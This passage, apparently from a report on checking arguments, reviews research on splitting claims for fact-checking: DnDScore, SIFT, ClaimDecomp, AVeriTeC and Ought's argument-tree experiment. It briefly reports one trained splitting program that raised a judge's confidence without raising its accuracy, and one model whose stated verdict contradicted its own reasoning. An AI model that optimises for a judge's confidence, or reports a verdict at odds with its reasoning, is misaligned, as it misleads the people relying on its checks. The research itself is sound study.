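DnDScore also protects a true claim from a mistake in the added context. One biography said of the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera that "he began his wrestling career", and the rewrite gave him another wrestler's real name. The judge rejected the rewritten claim on its own but accepted the atomic claim when given both. Accepting the atomic claim was right, but someone still has to catch the wrong name.

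To test whether the new verdicts were better, Wanner and colleagues had a person review 100 claims from answers to questions on a Reddit forum. They chose only claims where the judge had given different verdicts on the atomic claim and its stand-alone version. The annotator agreed with the verdict on the atomic claim alone in 16% of cases and with DnDScore in 76%. The annotator thought 54% of the atomic claims contained enough information to judge, compared with 88% of the stand-alone versions.

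Context helped in these disputed cases, but the annotator also agreed with 77% of the verdicts on the stand-alone versions by themselves. DnDScore's advantage here is that it makes clear which part of the claim the verdict is about, not that the verdict is more often right.

The lopsided change from false to true may also partly reflect judging errors. The prompt presents the stand-alone version as given, and that version usually repeats the atomic claim. The judge, a small model with 7 billion parameters, may sometimes have treated this context as evidence for the claim it was supposed to check. A review of 100 cases is too small to rule this out.

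### When splitting makes the verdict worse

This rewriting would be unnecessary if judges did just as well with the whole text. In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) compared judging the pieces with judging the whole text, using texts of different lengths, three splitting prompts and judges of different strength. They took the harmonic mean of the judge's scores for the pieces, a kind of average that one low score pulls down sharply, and accepted the text if the result was above 0.5. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on supported texts and the accuracy on unsupported ones, so guessing would score 50%.

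| Text | Judge | No splitting | VeriScore's prompt | WiCE's prompt | FActScore's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from Wikipedia | AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.3% | 56.9% |
| Sentences from Wikipedia | MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 76.8% | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT answers | MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| ChatGPT answers | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 64.4% | 57.9% |

On single sentences, splitting as finely as FActScore does raised the weak judge AlignScore's performance by two points and lowered the stronger MiniCheck's by nine. Without splitting, MiniCheck did much worse on the longer ChatGPT answers than on single sentences, and two of the three splitting prompts improved its performance on them slightly.

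To see what went wrong, Hu and colleagues read cases in which the judge was right about the whole text but wrong after splitting. They sorted the errors into four types:

- **Omission.** A text claimed that France cancelled the visas of 183 Pakistanis because Imran Khan had criticised President Macron. The splitter kept the cancellations and dropped the reason.
- **Ambiguity.** A sentence about Robert Koch and tuberculosis turned into claims such as "The bacterium was discovered in 1882", which could be about any bacterium.
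- **Over-decomposition.** From an answer about a Russian fighter jet, the splitter extracted "I am an AI language model."
- **Alteration.** A false statement that Ferdinand Marcos and José Rizal founded the World Bank came out as several claims that they did not.

Alteration is the most dangerous of these for anyone checking an argument. A judge would accept the altered claims about the World Bank, and the combination rule would then approve a false text even though every verdict was right.

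FActScore's prompt tended to split answers too finely, and VeriScore's tended to omit things. Having a language model review the splits for these errors and revise them recovered much of the accuracy lost by splitting. With FActScore's prompt and GPT-4o-mini, balanced accuracy on the ChatGPT answers rose from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly above the 65.3% for judging the answers whole.

Hu and colleagues explain the mixed results as a trade between accuracy and noise. Let *A*(*k*) be the judge's accuracy on a text of complexity *k*, with *k*ₒ for the original and *k*_d for the average piece. Let *e*ᵣ be the chance that one search for evidence misleads the judge, *E*ᵣ the accumulated search error over all the pieces, and *E*_d the error from splitting. Then splitting pays off if

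*A*(*k*_d) × (1 − *E*_d) × (1 − *E*ᵣ) > *A*(*k*ₒ) × (1 − *e*ᵣ)

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that *e*ᵣ is 5% and that splitting the text and searching for all the pieces together introduce 20% error. If a weak judge's accuracy rises from 60% on the whole text to 80% on the pieces, overall accuracy rises from 57% to 64%. If a strong judge's accuracy rises from 90% to 94%, overall accuracy falls from 86% to 75%, because the gain from easier questions is smaller than the added error.

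Hu and colleagues did not measure the two kinds of noise separately, so the formula is more of an explanation than a prediction. They did test its main consequence, that longer texts should benefit more from splitting. They built 3,000 texts of one to nine sentences from Bing Chat answers and had GPT-4o split each into a fixed number of claims. For single sentences, the F1 score fell steadily from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine claims. For five-sentence texts, it rose from 0.75 without splitting to 0.86 with three or four claims, then fell to 0.79 with nine. At every length, the best number of claims was no larger than the number of sentences.

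GPT-4o-mini, the strongest judge in these experiments, is weak by current standards. If the explanation is right, today's best models would gain less accuracy from splitting short texts. Splitting would still help people see which part of a text is wrong.

### Different judges prefer different sizes

If the best claim size depends on the judge, no single splitting prompt can suit every judge. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (Lu, Ziems and colleagues, 2025) measured this dependence by merging atomic facts into larger claims, two at a time. It defines a claim's atomicity as log₂ of the number of facts in it, so one fact has atomicity 0, two have 1 and four have 2. Despite the name, a higher value means a less atomic claim. A value of −1 marks fragments that are partly trivial, such as "String exists", from a fact about a poetry collection called *The String*.

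Each judge's confidence, measured as the gap between the probabilities it gave to "true" and "false", correlated strongly with accuracy (0.88). With retrieved passages as evidence, confidence peaked at one fact per claim for a Llama 3 model, two for an older Llama model, and four for a T5 model trained for fact-checking. DnDScore uses the older Llama model as its judge, so even well-written atomic claims may be smaller than ideal for that judge.

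Lu and colleagues then trained a small program to decide whether to split each claim further, rewarding it when the judge became more confident. On claims with two or four facts, confidence was on average 0.07 higher than with existing splitting methods. Accuracy rose by 0.12 for claims from PerplexityAI, which are concise and cite their sources.

On ChatGPT's claims, however, higher confidence did not bring higher accuracy. Lu and colleagues call the improvement there negligible, but for claims with four facts, the trained program was less accurate than all four existing methods under all three judge setups. With retrieved passages, for instance, its accuracy was 0.65, compared with 0.81 to 0.89 for the others. The program had learned to produce claims that the judge Judged with high confidence, whether or not the verdicts were correct. Someone who splits an argument to suit a particular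 judge also risks raising the judge's confidence without improving its accuracy.

### Cutting claims into fixed slots

A more rigid way to split a claim is to ask who, what, when, where, why and how. In *The Warrant Gap*, Dey and Collomosse (2026) tried this with three fairly small open models. They tested both whether the model's verdict was correct and whether the evidence it cited was enough to justify the claim. A model can call a true claim "supported" but cite a passage that is only on the same topic or gives a different date.

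Their procedure, SIFT, has four steps.

1. The model picks the slots that the claim fills. A claim with no stated reason, for example, has no "why".
2. For each slot, it copies out passages from the evidence that support or contradict that part.
3. The program combines the slots into a verdict. It accepts the claim if the passages cover the slots and no contradiction outweighs them.
4. The model goes back to the evidence with the whole claim and looks for a passage that supports or contradicts all of it. If it finds one, it changes the verdict to match.

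Stopping after step 3 gives the slot method without the repair. Dey and Collomosse compared both versions with a direct check, in which the model reads the claim and evidence and answers at once. They measured accuracy and the Warranted Supports Proportion (WSP):

WSP = ("supported" verdicts whose cited text entails the claim) ÷ (all "supported" verdicts)

A separate language model decides whether the text entails the claim. In FEVER and SciFact, one passage usually settles each claim, while 5PILS and DP come with a pool of retrieved documents. Each entry in the table gives the direct check, then slots alone, then slots with the repair:

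| Dataset | Model | Accuracy (%) | WSP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Qwen3-4B | 88.2 → 64.6 → 84.5 | 68.7 → 56.1 → 72.6 |
| FEVER | Llama3.1-8B | 81.7 → 69.0 → 74.7 | 47.8 → 59.5 → 62.7 |
| FEVER | Gemma2-9B | 88.7 → 61.1 → 78.7 | 49.7 → 50.5 → 59.3 |
| SciFact | Qwen3-4B | 69.7 → 71.3 → 75.5 | 48.1 → 43.9 → 48.3 |
| SciFact | Llama3.1-8B | 67.6 → 56.4 → 56.9 | 29.9 → 55.6 → 54.8 |
| SciFact | Gemma2-9B | 76.1 → 68.6 → 77.7 | 40.0 → 40.9 → 44.6 |
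| 5PILS | Qwen3-4B | 71.8 → 71.1 → 74.3 | 50.2 → 54.4 → 55.8 |
| 5PILS | Llama3.1-8B | 76.4 → 69.3 → 70.5 | 34.9 → 66.4 → 66.9 |
| 5PILS | Gemma2-9B | 74.8 → 66.2 → 69.9 | 44.8 → 58.7 → 56.3 |
| DP | Qwen3-4B | 57.9 → 41.5 → 52.2 | 45.9 → 29.7 → 44.9 |
| DP | Llama3.1-8B | 67.4 → 51.4 → 53.8 | 29.7 → 72.5 → 68.1 |
| DP | Gemma2-9B | 61.9 → 66.3 → 67.4 | 37.2 → 54.5 → 49.8 |

Slots alone reduced accuracy in ten of the twelve combinations. The worst losses were on FEVER's short claims, where Gemma dropped from 88.7% to 61.1% and Qwen from 88.2% to 64.6%. A short claim has little to put in each slot, so the slots become vague, disconnected fragments. Accuracy rose only for Qwen on SciFact, by 1.6 points, and for Gemma on DP, by 4.4 points.

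Checking the evidence against the whole claim recovered 53.2% of the accuracy lost in those ten combinations. The same calculation for each model gives about 77% for Qwen and 66% for Gemma but only 21% for Llama.

The direct check does less well when judged by the evidence it cites. With the direct check, Llama judged 67.4% of the DP claims correctly, but the text it cited was adequate evidence for only 29.7% of the claims it marked "supported". Slots raised WSP in nine of the twelve combinations, and slots with the repair had a higher WSP than the direct check in eleven. Some of the direct check's advantage in accuracy therefore comes from correct verdicts with inadequate evidence. This matters when checking a justification, because a justification is supposed to show why its conclusion holds.

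A model can raise its WSP by answering "supported" only in easy cases, so Dey and Collomosse report WSP alongside accuracy. They also tested the entailment model on 2,036 "supported" verdicts from FEVER and SciFact, using evidence that people had selected. When this model classified a claim as licensed by the evidence, the human label agreed 97.8% of the time, but it missed about a fifth of the claims that the evidence supported. No comparable human evidence exists for 5PILS and DP, where models have to combine several documents and where WSP matters most. WSP also can't detect an undercutting defeater, a fact outside the cited passage that stops the passage from supporting the claim.

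Dey and Collomosse repeated the test with atomic claims instead of slots, accepting a text only if every claim in it passed. Compared with the direct check, accuracy rose in six combinations and fell in six. The largest loss was 7.4 points, compared with 27.6 for slots. WSP rose in all twelve. This suggests that forcing every claim into the same form, rather than splitting itself, caused most of the lost accuracy. They kept the slots because a later part of their system needs a fixed form to detect evidence patched together from documents about different events. They also acknowledge that slots suit claims about events better than long causal chains or statistical reasoning, both of which are common in justifications.

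In a further test, the judge had the full claim as context when checking each atomic claim. Accuracy rose in nine of the twelve combinations, but WSP fell in eleven, because the judge labeled claims "supported" more often and its evidence was sufficient less often. DnDScore's verdicts also shifted toward "supported" when the judge had more context. Context can resolve a real ambiguity, but it may also make a judge more likely to accept a claim.

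### The price of restoring context

The repairs that work give the judge back some of the context that splitting removed. Molecular facts add a description of the subject, DnDScore adds a version of the claim that includes its context, and SIFT checks the entire claim, which is close to the check that splitting was meant to replace. As a result, the checks are no longer fully independent.

A checker combining the answers should account for any added description that several claims share. Suppose ten claims about a person all include the same added description, which has a 10% chance of being wrong, and nothing else can go wrong. If the description is right, all ten claims hold, so the chance that they all hold is 0.9. The product rule would count this one risk ten times and give 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Repeating the checks with other judges wouldn't help much, because they would all read the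 same description.

Added context also gives a dishonest author more room to influence the judge. In Gunjal and Durrett's experiment, turning atomic facts into molecular ones lengthened them from about eight words to fifteen. With the same 10,000-word vocabulary, this increases the number of possible contents for a template's slot from 10³² to 10⁶⁰.

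## Asking yes/no questions, and how much of the verdict the answers recover

Once a claim makes sense by itself, the checker has to turn it into a question and decide which answers to allow. "The panel is the most deeply burnt spot" can become "Is the panel the most deeply burnt spot?", with yes and no as the only replies. Yes/no answers are quick to give and easy to count, but they leave out much of what the judge thinks.

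### What a closed answer leaves out

A yes/no answer conveys at most one bit of information. If the checker expects a yes with probability *p*, the answer conveys on average

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits

A yes/no answer gives an average of 1 bit of information when the probability of a yes, *p*, is 0.5, but 0.47 bits when *p* is 0.9, so a yes to a claim that was probably true anyway adds little. Some verdicts need several bits. The American fact-checking site PolitiFact uses six ratings, from "pants on fire" to "true", and two yes/no questions can't distinguish all six because they have only four possible patterns of answers.

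A yes/no answer also omits how confident the judge was. Suppose a judge finds each of six independent steps 55% likely and says yes to all of them. The argument then passes under the "all must pass" rule, although the chance that all six steps hold is below 3%.

Some questions have no good yes/no answer. "Did the fault in the panel start the fire?" presupposes that the panel had a fault. If it had none, "yes" is wrong, and "no" suggests that there was a fault but it didn't start the fire.

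Checkers can add a "cannot tell" option or ask for a probability instead. Here is how a judge might answer in each format:

| Judge's situation | Yes/no | Yes/no/cannot tell | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence for the claim | Yes | Yes | 0.95 |
| Weak evidence for the claim | Yes | Yes or cannot tell, depending on the judge's caution | 0.6 |
| No evidence either way | A guess | Cannot tell | 0.5 |
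| Strong evidence on both sides | A guess | Cannot tell | 0.5 |
| The question presupposes something false | A misleading no | Cannot tell | No suitable number |

A probability is the most informative answer format for ordinary uncertainty if the judge's numbers are reliable, but it doesn't distinguish missing evidence from balanced evidence. An answer of "cannot tell" doesn't distinguish them either, and it also covers badly posed questions.

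Judges also differ in how readily they say "cannot tell". Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, gave language models 300 claims, each with the evidence human annotators had collected and some passages written for other claims. The models could answer "supported", "refuted", "not enough information" or "conflicting evidence". A model with 9 billion parameters was right on 186 claims, and one from the same family with 27 billion was right on 156.

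When the larger model gave a definite verdict, it was right 81% of the time, compared with 75% for the smaller one, so it wasn't worse at reading. But it answered "not enough information" for 151 claims, compared with 93 for the smaller model, and that was the correct answer for only 45 of the claims. The difference was mostly caution, so counting the yes answers would make the larger model seem to have found many more weak claims.

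The option doesn't stop judges from guessing either. When the researchers removed the annotated evidence and left only the passages written for other claims, the models still reached a verdict on 7% to 14% of the claims. Some of these verdicts may have come from what the models remembered from training.

An answer can contradict the judge's reasoning. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) describe such a case in a companion paper, *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* The claim said that the Labor Day holiday was incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model found the sentence showing otherwise and concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted, but entered "supported" as its verdict. A bare yes or no would have hidden this contradiction. Because no passage backed "supported", a program then changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

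### The fire report in a template

The template "Does [evidence] support [claim]?" suits some lines of the fire report much better than others:

| Line of the report | Attempt to use the template | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| The fire probably began in the panel | Does [the panel is the most deeply burnt spot] support [the fire began in the panel]? | Yes, though "probably" has gone |
| The panel is the most deeply burnt spot | Does [the set of site photographs] support [the panel is the most deeply burnt spot]? | After rewording, because the checker has to supply the evidence |
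| A neighbour first saw smoke there | Does [the neighbour's statement] support [smoke first appeared at the panel]? | After rewording, which turns a claim about what he saw into one about the smoke |
| Deep burning usually marks the origin | Does [a study of test fires] support [deep burning usually marks the origin]? | After rewording, if somebody can find such a study |
| No other cause fits better | Does [the whole file] support [no other cause fits better]? | No, because the judge has to compare every cause |
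| The insurer should treat it as electrical | Does [the fire began in the panel] support [the insurer should treat it as electrical]? | No, because the answer also depends on the policy and the cost of a mistake |

Even where the template fits, "support" is ambiguous. It can mean that the evidence makes the claim more likely than before, or that it makes the claim likely enough to accept. Suppose the fire could have started in any of ten equally likely places, including the panel. Deep burning at the panel is three times as likely if the fire started there as if it started elsewhere. Finding that burning raises the probability that the fire started at the panel from 10% to 25%. Two judges who agree on all these numbers could still reasonably disagree about whether the burning supports the claim.

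The template also lets whoever fills it in choose the wording in its slots. One investigator might write "the panel is the most deeply burnt spot" and another "the panel beside the broken window is the most deeply burnt spot". Both fit the template, but the second gives the judge a reason for doubt.

Chen, Sriram and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims*, compare "Are all students in Georgia required to attend chronically failing schools?" with the same question without "all". The two could easily have different answers, but BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, gives the pair 0.99 out of 1. A program that relied on BERTScore to catch changes of wording would miss this one.

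A vague claim can make judges disagree even when they read the same evidence. In a test of the fact-checking system *CAAFC* (2026), one model called a claim about living standards true because GDP per person had fallen steadily. Another called it unverifiable because the claim didn't specify a period or a measure of living standards. Both answers are defensible, and a tally of yes and no answers wouldn't show that the claim's wording caused the disagreement.

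### Can yes/no answers reproduce a fact-checker's rating?

Chen and colleagues tested this with a dataset called ClaimDecomp. They took 1,200 complex political claims from PolitiFact, each with a paragraph in which the site's fact-checkers explain their rating. Freelancers with experience in literature or politics read the paragraph, wrote the yes/no questions that it answers, and marked each answer as yes, no or unknown. Two people did this for every claim, which produced 6,555 questions, or about 2.7 per person per claim.

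About two questions per claim were literal, meaning a reader could derive them from the claim's wording. About one was implied, meaning the reader needed further knowledge to think of it. For example, a Facebook post stated that the American politician Nancy Pelosi bought Tesla stock the day before President Biden signed an order for electric government vehicles. A literal question is whether she bought the stock the day before the signing. An implied one is whether the purchase was improper insider trading, which the post clearly suggests but never states.

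Pairs of annotators mostly covered the same ground. On average, 18% of one person's questions had no equivalent in the other's set.

Chen and colleagues turned the answers into a rating with the fraction-supported rule, using the share of yes answers as the score *v*. They divided the range from 0 to 1 into six equal intervals, one for each PolitiFact rating, and compared the results with the real ratings of 50 claims. Macro-F1 in the table is the average F1 score over the six ratings.

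| Method | Exact matches | Macro-F1 | Average distance from the real rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of yes answers | 29% | 0.30 | 1.05 ratings |
| The same, after a person removed unrelated questions | 45% | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Always the most common rating | 23% | 0.06 | 1.31 |
| Random guesses that follow the frequency of each rating | 18% | 0.16 | 1.68 |

The answers recover some of the verdict, since the score they produce is typically about one rating off. But the score matches the rating less than a third of the time, which is weak given that people wrote and answered the questions with the fact-checkers' explanation in front of them. Removing the unrelated questions, only 0.3 per claim on average, helped a great deal.

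Part of the loss comes from the combination rule. With three questions, *v* can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so the rule can't return "false" or "half true". It also treats "unknown" like "no", although not knowing whether Pelosi bought the stock that day is different from knowing that she didn't.

The rule also gives every question the same weight. One claim compared how the stock market reacted to the elections of Trump, Obama and Bush. Two of its questions had the answer yes and two had the answer no, so the rule gave "half true", but PolitiFact had rated the claim "barely true". The claim suggests that Obama's election caused a crash, and the question about that presumably mattered more than the questions about percentages. A few questions were also worded so that a yes was evidence against the claim. A better rule could correct for weight and direction, but somebody would have to judge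 how much each question matters, because the yes/no answers don't include that information.

Finding the questions is hard too. Chen and colleagues trained a language model to write them from the claim alone, and it produced 74% of the literal questions but only 18% of the implied ones. With the fact-checkers' explanation as well, it produced 95% of the literal questions and 50% of the implied ones. Today's models would probably do better, but the checker may still need to know something about the answer to think of the right question.

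The questions were more useful for finding evidence. When a program searched PolitiFact's articles for relevant paragraphs, its F1 score was 0.37 using the original claim and 0.60 using the human-written questions. A person scored 0.69. So a list of questions can be useful even if nobody can calculate the verdict from the answers.

### What people ask when answers are open

ClaimDecomp required yes/no questions. Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023), in *AVeriTeC*, allowed other kinds. Their dataset has 4,568 real claims from 50 fact-checking organizations, with about 2.6 questions per claim and answers from the web. The answers break down as follows:

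| Type of answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Extractive (copied from a source) | 53% |
| Abstractive (in the annotator's own words) | 26% |
| Yes or no | 17% |
| Unanswerable | 4% |

Only about one answer in six was a yes or no. The instructions encouraged annotators to copy answers from sources where they could, which probably raised the share of extractive answers. Still, to turn a question such as "What were US greenhouse gas emissions in 2007?" into a yes/no question, the asker would have to guess the number first.

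AVeriTeC also tests whether the answers are enough to reach a verdict. One annotator wrote the questions and answers and chose a verdict. A different annotator, who saw only the claim and the question-answer pairs, then chose a verdict. If the two disagreed, new annotators repeated both steps, and if the verdicts still differed, the researchers discarded the claim.

Between 24% and 28% of the claims in each part of the final dataset went through this second round, so even with open answers, the first attempt to split up a fact-check often failed to lead another person to the same verdict. The process also removes claims whose verdicts people repeatedly failed to recover from the pieces, which makes AVeriTeC easier than fact-checking in general.

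The second annotator also had to write a justification linking the answers to the verdict. Schlichtkrull and colleagues explain that this link may be "substantial", the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's term for an inference that goes beyond what the evidence strictly implies. In their example, someone claims that 50% of a group were vaccinated by February 1st, and a source shows that only 33% were vaccinated by January 31st. The source doesn't contradict the claim, but the annotator can reason that such a jump in one day is very unlikely, a warrant that isn't in any of the answers.

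Some claims need a written explanation because they are true but misleading. AVeriTeC has a separate label, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", for these claims and for those on which sources disagree. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a politician who stated in 2020 that the US had succeeded in cutting its greenhouse gas emissions in previous years. Emissions were lower in 2017 than in 2007, but they rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018. The correct answer to "Did emissions fall between 2007 and 2017?" is yes, but that answer helps the politician mislead people.

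The original AVeriTeC program applied the conflicting-evidence label whenever one answer seemed to support a claim and another seemed to refute it. Even with human-written answers, only 10% of the claims it labelled this way were labelled correctly, often because it treated background information as a contradiction. Newer models tend to miss conflicting claims. Of the 45 in the comparison by Pavlíček and colleagues, the 9-billion-parameter model identified seven, and three larger models identified one, one and none.

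### One question, many decompositions

AVeriTeC's annotators often asked different questions to reach a verdict. One might compare drinking in South Africa and other African countries by asking where South Africa ranks, while another might ask how many litres the average person drinks. When a second group of annotators wrote new questions for 100 claims, the wording overlapped little with the original questions, but the verdicts agreed fairly well (κ = 0.62, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement).

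Geva, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) studied how people split questions in *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?*, which introduced StrategyQA, a set of 2,780 yes/no questions whose steps are not stated in the wording. To answer the title question, a person has to think of comparing when Aristotle lived with when the laptop was invented. Annotators split each question into about three steps, such as these for "Can a microwave melt a Toyota Prius battery?":

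1. What kind of battery does a Toyota Prius use?
2. What is that battery made of?
3. What is the melting point of that material?
4. Can a microwave reach that temperature?

The overall question has a yes/no answer, but three of its four steps do not. Separate judges also cannot answer the steps at the same time, because each step depends on the previous answer. Someone could turn a step into a yes/no question, such as "Is the melting point below 1,000 °C?", but they would need to know roughly the answer to choose a useful number.

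Geva and colleagues note that a question can have many valid strategies and that people can phrase the same strategy in several ways. But when two people each split the same 50 questions, they followed the same line of reasoning on 44. The researchers had guided them with the facts that each question's author had in mind, so people who started from the question alone would probably agree less.

StrategyQA also excludes the most troublesome questions, those without a definite or at least very likely answer, such as "Are hamburgers considered a sandwich?" It would accept "Does wood conduct electricity?" with the answer no, while acknowledging that damp wood might. This simplification is reasonable for a quiz, but an investigator looking at a wet wooden beam beside a live cable needs to know about the exception.

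### How accurate question-based fact-checking is now

Recent figures for AVeriTeC vary widely, mainly because they measure different things. The official score credits a correct verdict only if the system also found adequate evidence. Akhtar and colleagues report that the winner of the 2025 competition scored 33.2% under this rule. The organizers limited entrants to openly available models, a single graphics card and an average of one minute per claim, so the competition did not test the best achievable performance.

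The score also depends heavily on how the organizers compare evidence. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025), the winning team's paper, reprints the results under the old measure, which matched words, and the new one. The new measure splits the evidence into atomic facts and has a language model compare them. The organizers' baseline system had the highest score under the old measure, 0.50 against the winner's 0.41. Under the new measure, the baseline scored 0.20 and the winner 0.33.

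Accuracy is higher when only the verdict is scored. *ClaimCheck* (2025) lists 75.2% for a system called HerO on AVeriTeC's 500 development claims. But since journalists mostly check claims that look false, answering "refuted" every time would score 61% on the same claims.

These systems also have to find their evidence, so a better test of splitting is to give the judge the human-written answers and ask for the verdict. In the study by Pavlíček and colleagues, the best single model recovered 62% of the verdicts this way. Asking it five times with the passages in a different order and taking the majority answer raised this to 65%. The models were fairly small, and the sample deliberately included more of the difficult labels than usual.

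However, a correct verdict doesn't prove that the judge got it from the answers. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) gave AVeriTeC claims without any evidence to Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model from Meta, and it still got 64.0% of the verdicts right. Evidence retrieved by a program raised this to 70.8%. In a further test, replacing retrieved evidence with the human-collected evidence improved the model's accuracy by 14 percentage points, so the answers do help. But the model may have known many of the claims from training or picked up clues from their wording, and verdicts it could reach that way can't count as recovered from the answers.

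It is also unclear how far these results apply to justifications about causes, like the fire report. Only 8.1% of the claims in the 2025 AVeriTeC test set are causal, while 38.8% are numerical, and Akhtar and colleagues note that causal claims are typically harder to verify.

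## Judging one step without seeing the rest

In most of the fact-checking studies described so far, the judge could see the whole claim. Judging one step in isolation is stricter. A strong opening can't make up for a weak later step, but the judge also can't see anything elsewhere in the text that would have changed the verdict.

### Ought's argument trees

Ought's 2020 experiment with film reviews tested this directly on people. Each argument was a tree with a claim about a review at its root, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert who wrote the claim had read the whole review and was at least 90% sure whether the claim was true or false. Ought treated that opinion as the right answer. Each tree came in three versions:

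- **Depth 0:** the root claim alone.
- **Depth 1:** the root claim, with quotations for and against it.
- **Depth 2:** the root claim, subclaims that support it, quotations that support each subclaim, and quotations that undermine each step.

The analysis covers 49 trees, 24 with true root claims and 25 with false ones. Their depth-2 versions had 207 steps, about four per tree. Participants gave 2,722 judgments across the three versions, with at least four people judging each step.

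Pooling these judgments required choosing a percentile and a threshold. If four judges gave a step 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, for example, the 25th percentile would be 17.5%. A step passed if the value at the chosen percentile exceeded the threshold, and the weakest-link rule accepted a tree only if all its steps passed.

Without any evidence, the judges gave true and false claims the same median credence of 50%, and when they had to choose, they got 20 of 51 claims right. They couldn't recognise true claims from the wording, so any success with the larger trees came from the arguments and quotations.

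For each depth, Ought looked for the settings with the highest recall (the share of true claims accepted) that kept precision (the share of accepted claims that are true) above 80%. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right.

| Version | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
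| Depth 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Depth 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

(The first two rows include two extra trees that lacked enough judgments at depth 2.)

At its best, the method rarely accepted a false claim but rejected more than half of the true ones. For comparison, rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time.

Ought chose these settings after seeing the data, and other settings gave much worse results for the same depth-2 judgments:

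| Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

With seven or eight judgments per step, the 1st percentile is almost the same as the lowest judgment, so the best rule let the most sceptical judge reject an argument. This worked because the judges tended to believe what they read. Their mean credence was above 50% for most steps, even when the claim was false, so a strong doubt was much more informative than a typical yes.

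This sensitivity matters because someone checking a new argument doesn't know the right answer and can't tune the settings to it. The 25th percentile with a threshold of 50% would have been a sensible choice in advance, but about two in five of the claims it accepted were false. Trying many settings on 49 trees will also turn up a good one partly by luck. Even without that problem, 10 correct acceptances out of 11 is weak evidence, since a standard 95% confidence interval for the precision runs from about 62% to 98%.

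The experiment also doesn't show that splitting an argument further helps. At depth 1, 33 of 51 trees came out right, compared with 34 of 49 at depth 2. Some depth-2 judges also saw up to 400 characters of subclaims, while depth-1 judges saw 200 characters of quotations. Ought acknowledges that even with this advantage, depth 2 did hardly any better.

Ought didn't test closed checks either, because its judges gave probabilities. The third row of the table comes closest to a yes/no version. If judges say yes whenever they would give a probability above 50%, that row roughly corresponds to requiring a yes from three quarters of them. The settings that worked better depended on how strongly the most sceptical judge doubted a step, which yes/no answers don't show.

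The experiment had other limitations. The experts worked for Ought, chose claims that suited small trees, and built the trees themselves. The claims were also close to the text, so the experiment reveals little about arguments that need longer chains of inference. Many participants judged several steps of the same tree, so their judgments were not fully isolated, although Ought tried to avoid this and excluded people who said it had affected them.

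### What the isolated judges missed

Ought analysed the errors the method made with the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. It counted nine false claims that the method accepted, although the precision and recall for that setting imply eight. Ought blames eight of the nine errors partly on judges who failed to notice missing evidence, and eight partly on steps that were still too complex. Most of these trees had both problems.

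One claim was that the reviewer was glad that a film's *political statement* had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer discussed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. No subclaim gave the politics as the reason for the excitement, though this gap is easy to miss. The reviewer actually wanted people to see the film's artistic treatment of history. The expert arguing against the claim could respond only with quotations, which couldn't state that a subclaim was missing.

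In another case, the quotations were real but misleading out of context. The claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations described them as "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". Someone who sees only these phrases may well picture teenagers. The reviewer meant immature adults, which is clear from other parts of the review, such as a mention that one of them has graduated from college.

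Ought describes the general pattern with *S* for the claim, *q* for the quotation and *t* for the full text:

*P*(*S* | *q*) > 0.6, but *P*(*S* | *q*, *t*) < 0.1

The judge who answers 60% is reasoning well from the quotation. The answer is still wrong, and better judges wouldn't fix it.

A good rebuttal might, but rebuttals in the experiment were limited to 200 characters, whereas a review might have 5,000. As a rough calculation, suppose a review contains four independent, equally strong hints that together move a judge from 60% to 10%. The odds fall from 1.5 to about 0.11, a factor of 13.5, so each hint divides them by about 1.9. A rebuttal with room for one hint would move the judge only from 60% to 44%, and one with room for two would move the judge to 29%. Someone who reads the whole review gets all four hints without having to select any.

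Scattered evidence also led the method to reject true claims. Of the 12 true claims it rejected, six had evidence too ambiguous or indirect to fit into a small tree. A paragraph in one review describes what the film's heroine, Ruth, puts up with: an old racist makes her job at a nursing home unpleasant, a truck blows smoke at her in traffic, and a stranger in a bar spoils the plot of her book. Ought reads the paragraph as praise for the film, but the reviewer never says in it that the film is good.

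The errors also had causes other than isolation. Mistakes by the experts who wrote the claims and trees contributed to eight of the 12 wrong rejections, and some claims turned out not to be clearly true or false. Better quality control would have prevented some of these errors.

### Working with little time or context

A 2018 experiment restricted what people knew in a different way. Between September and November, volunteers solved programming puzzles as a relay. Each person had ten minutes to work on a shared document and program before someone new took over. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website of problems that require both math and programming, and would have taken one participant working alone 20 to 90 minutes.

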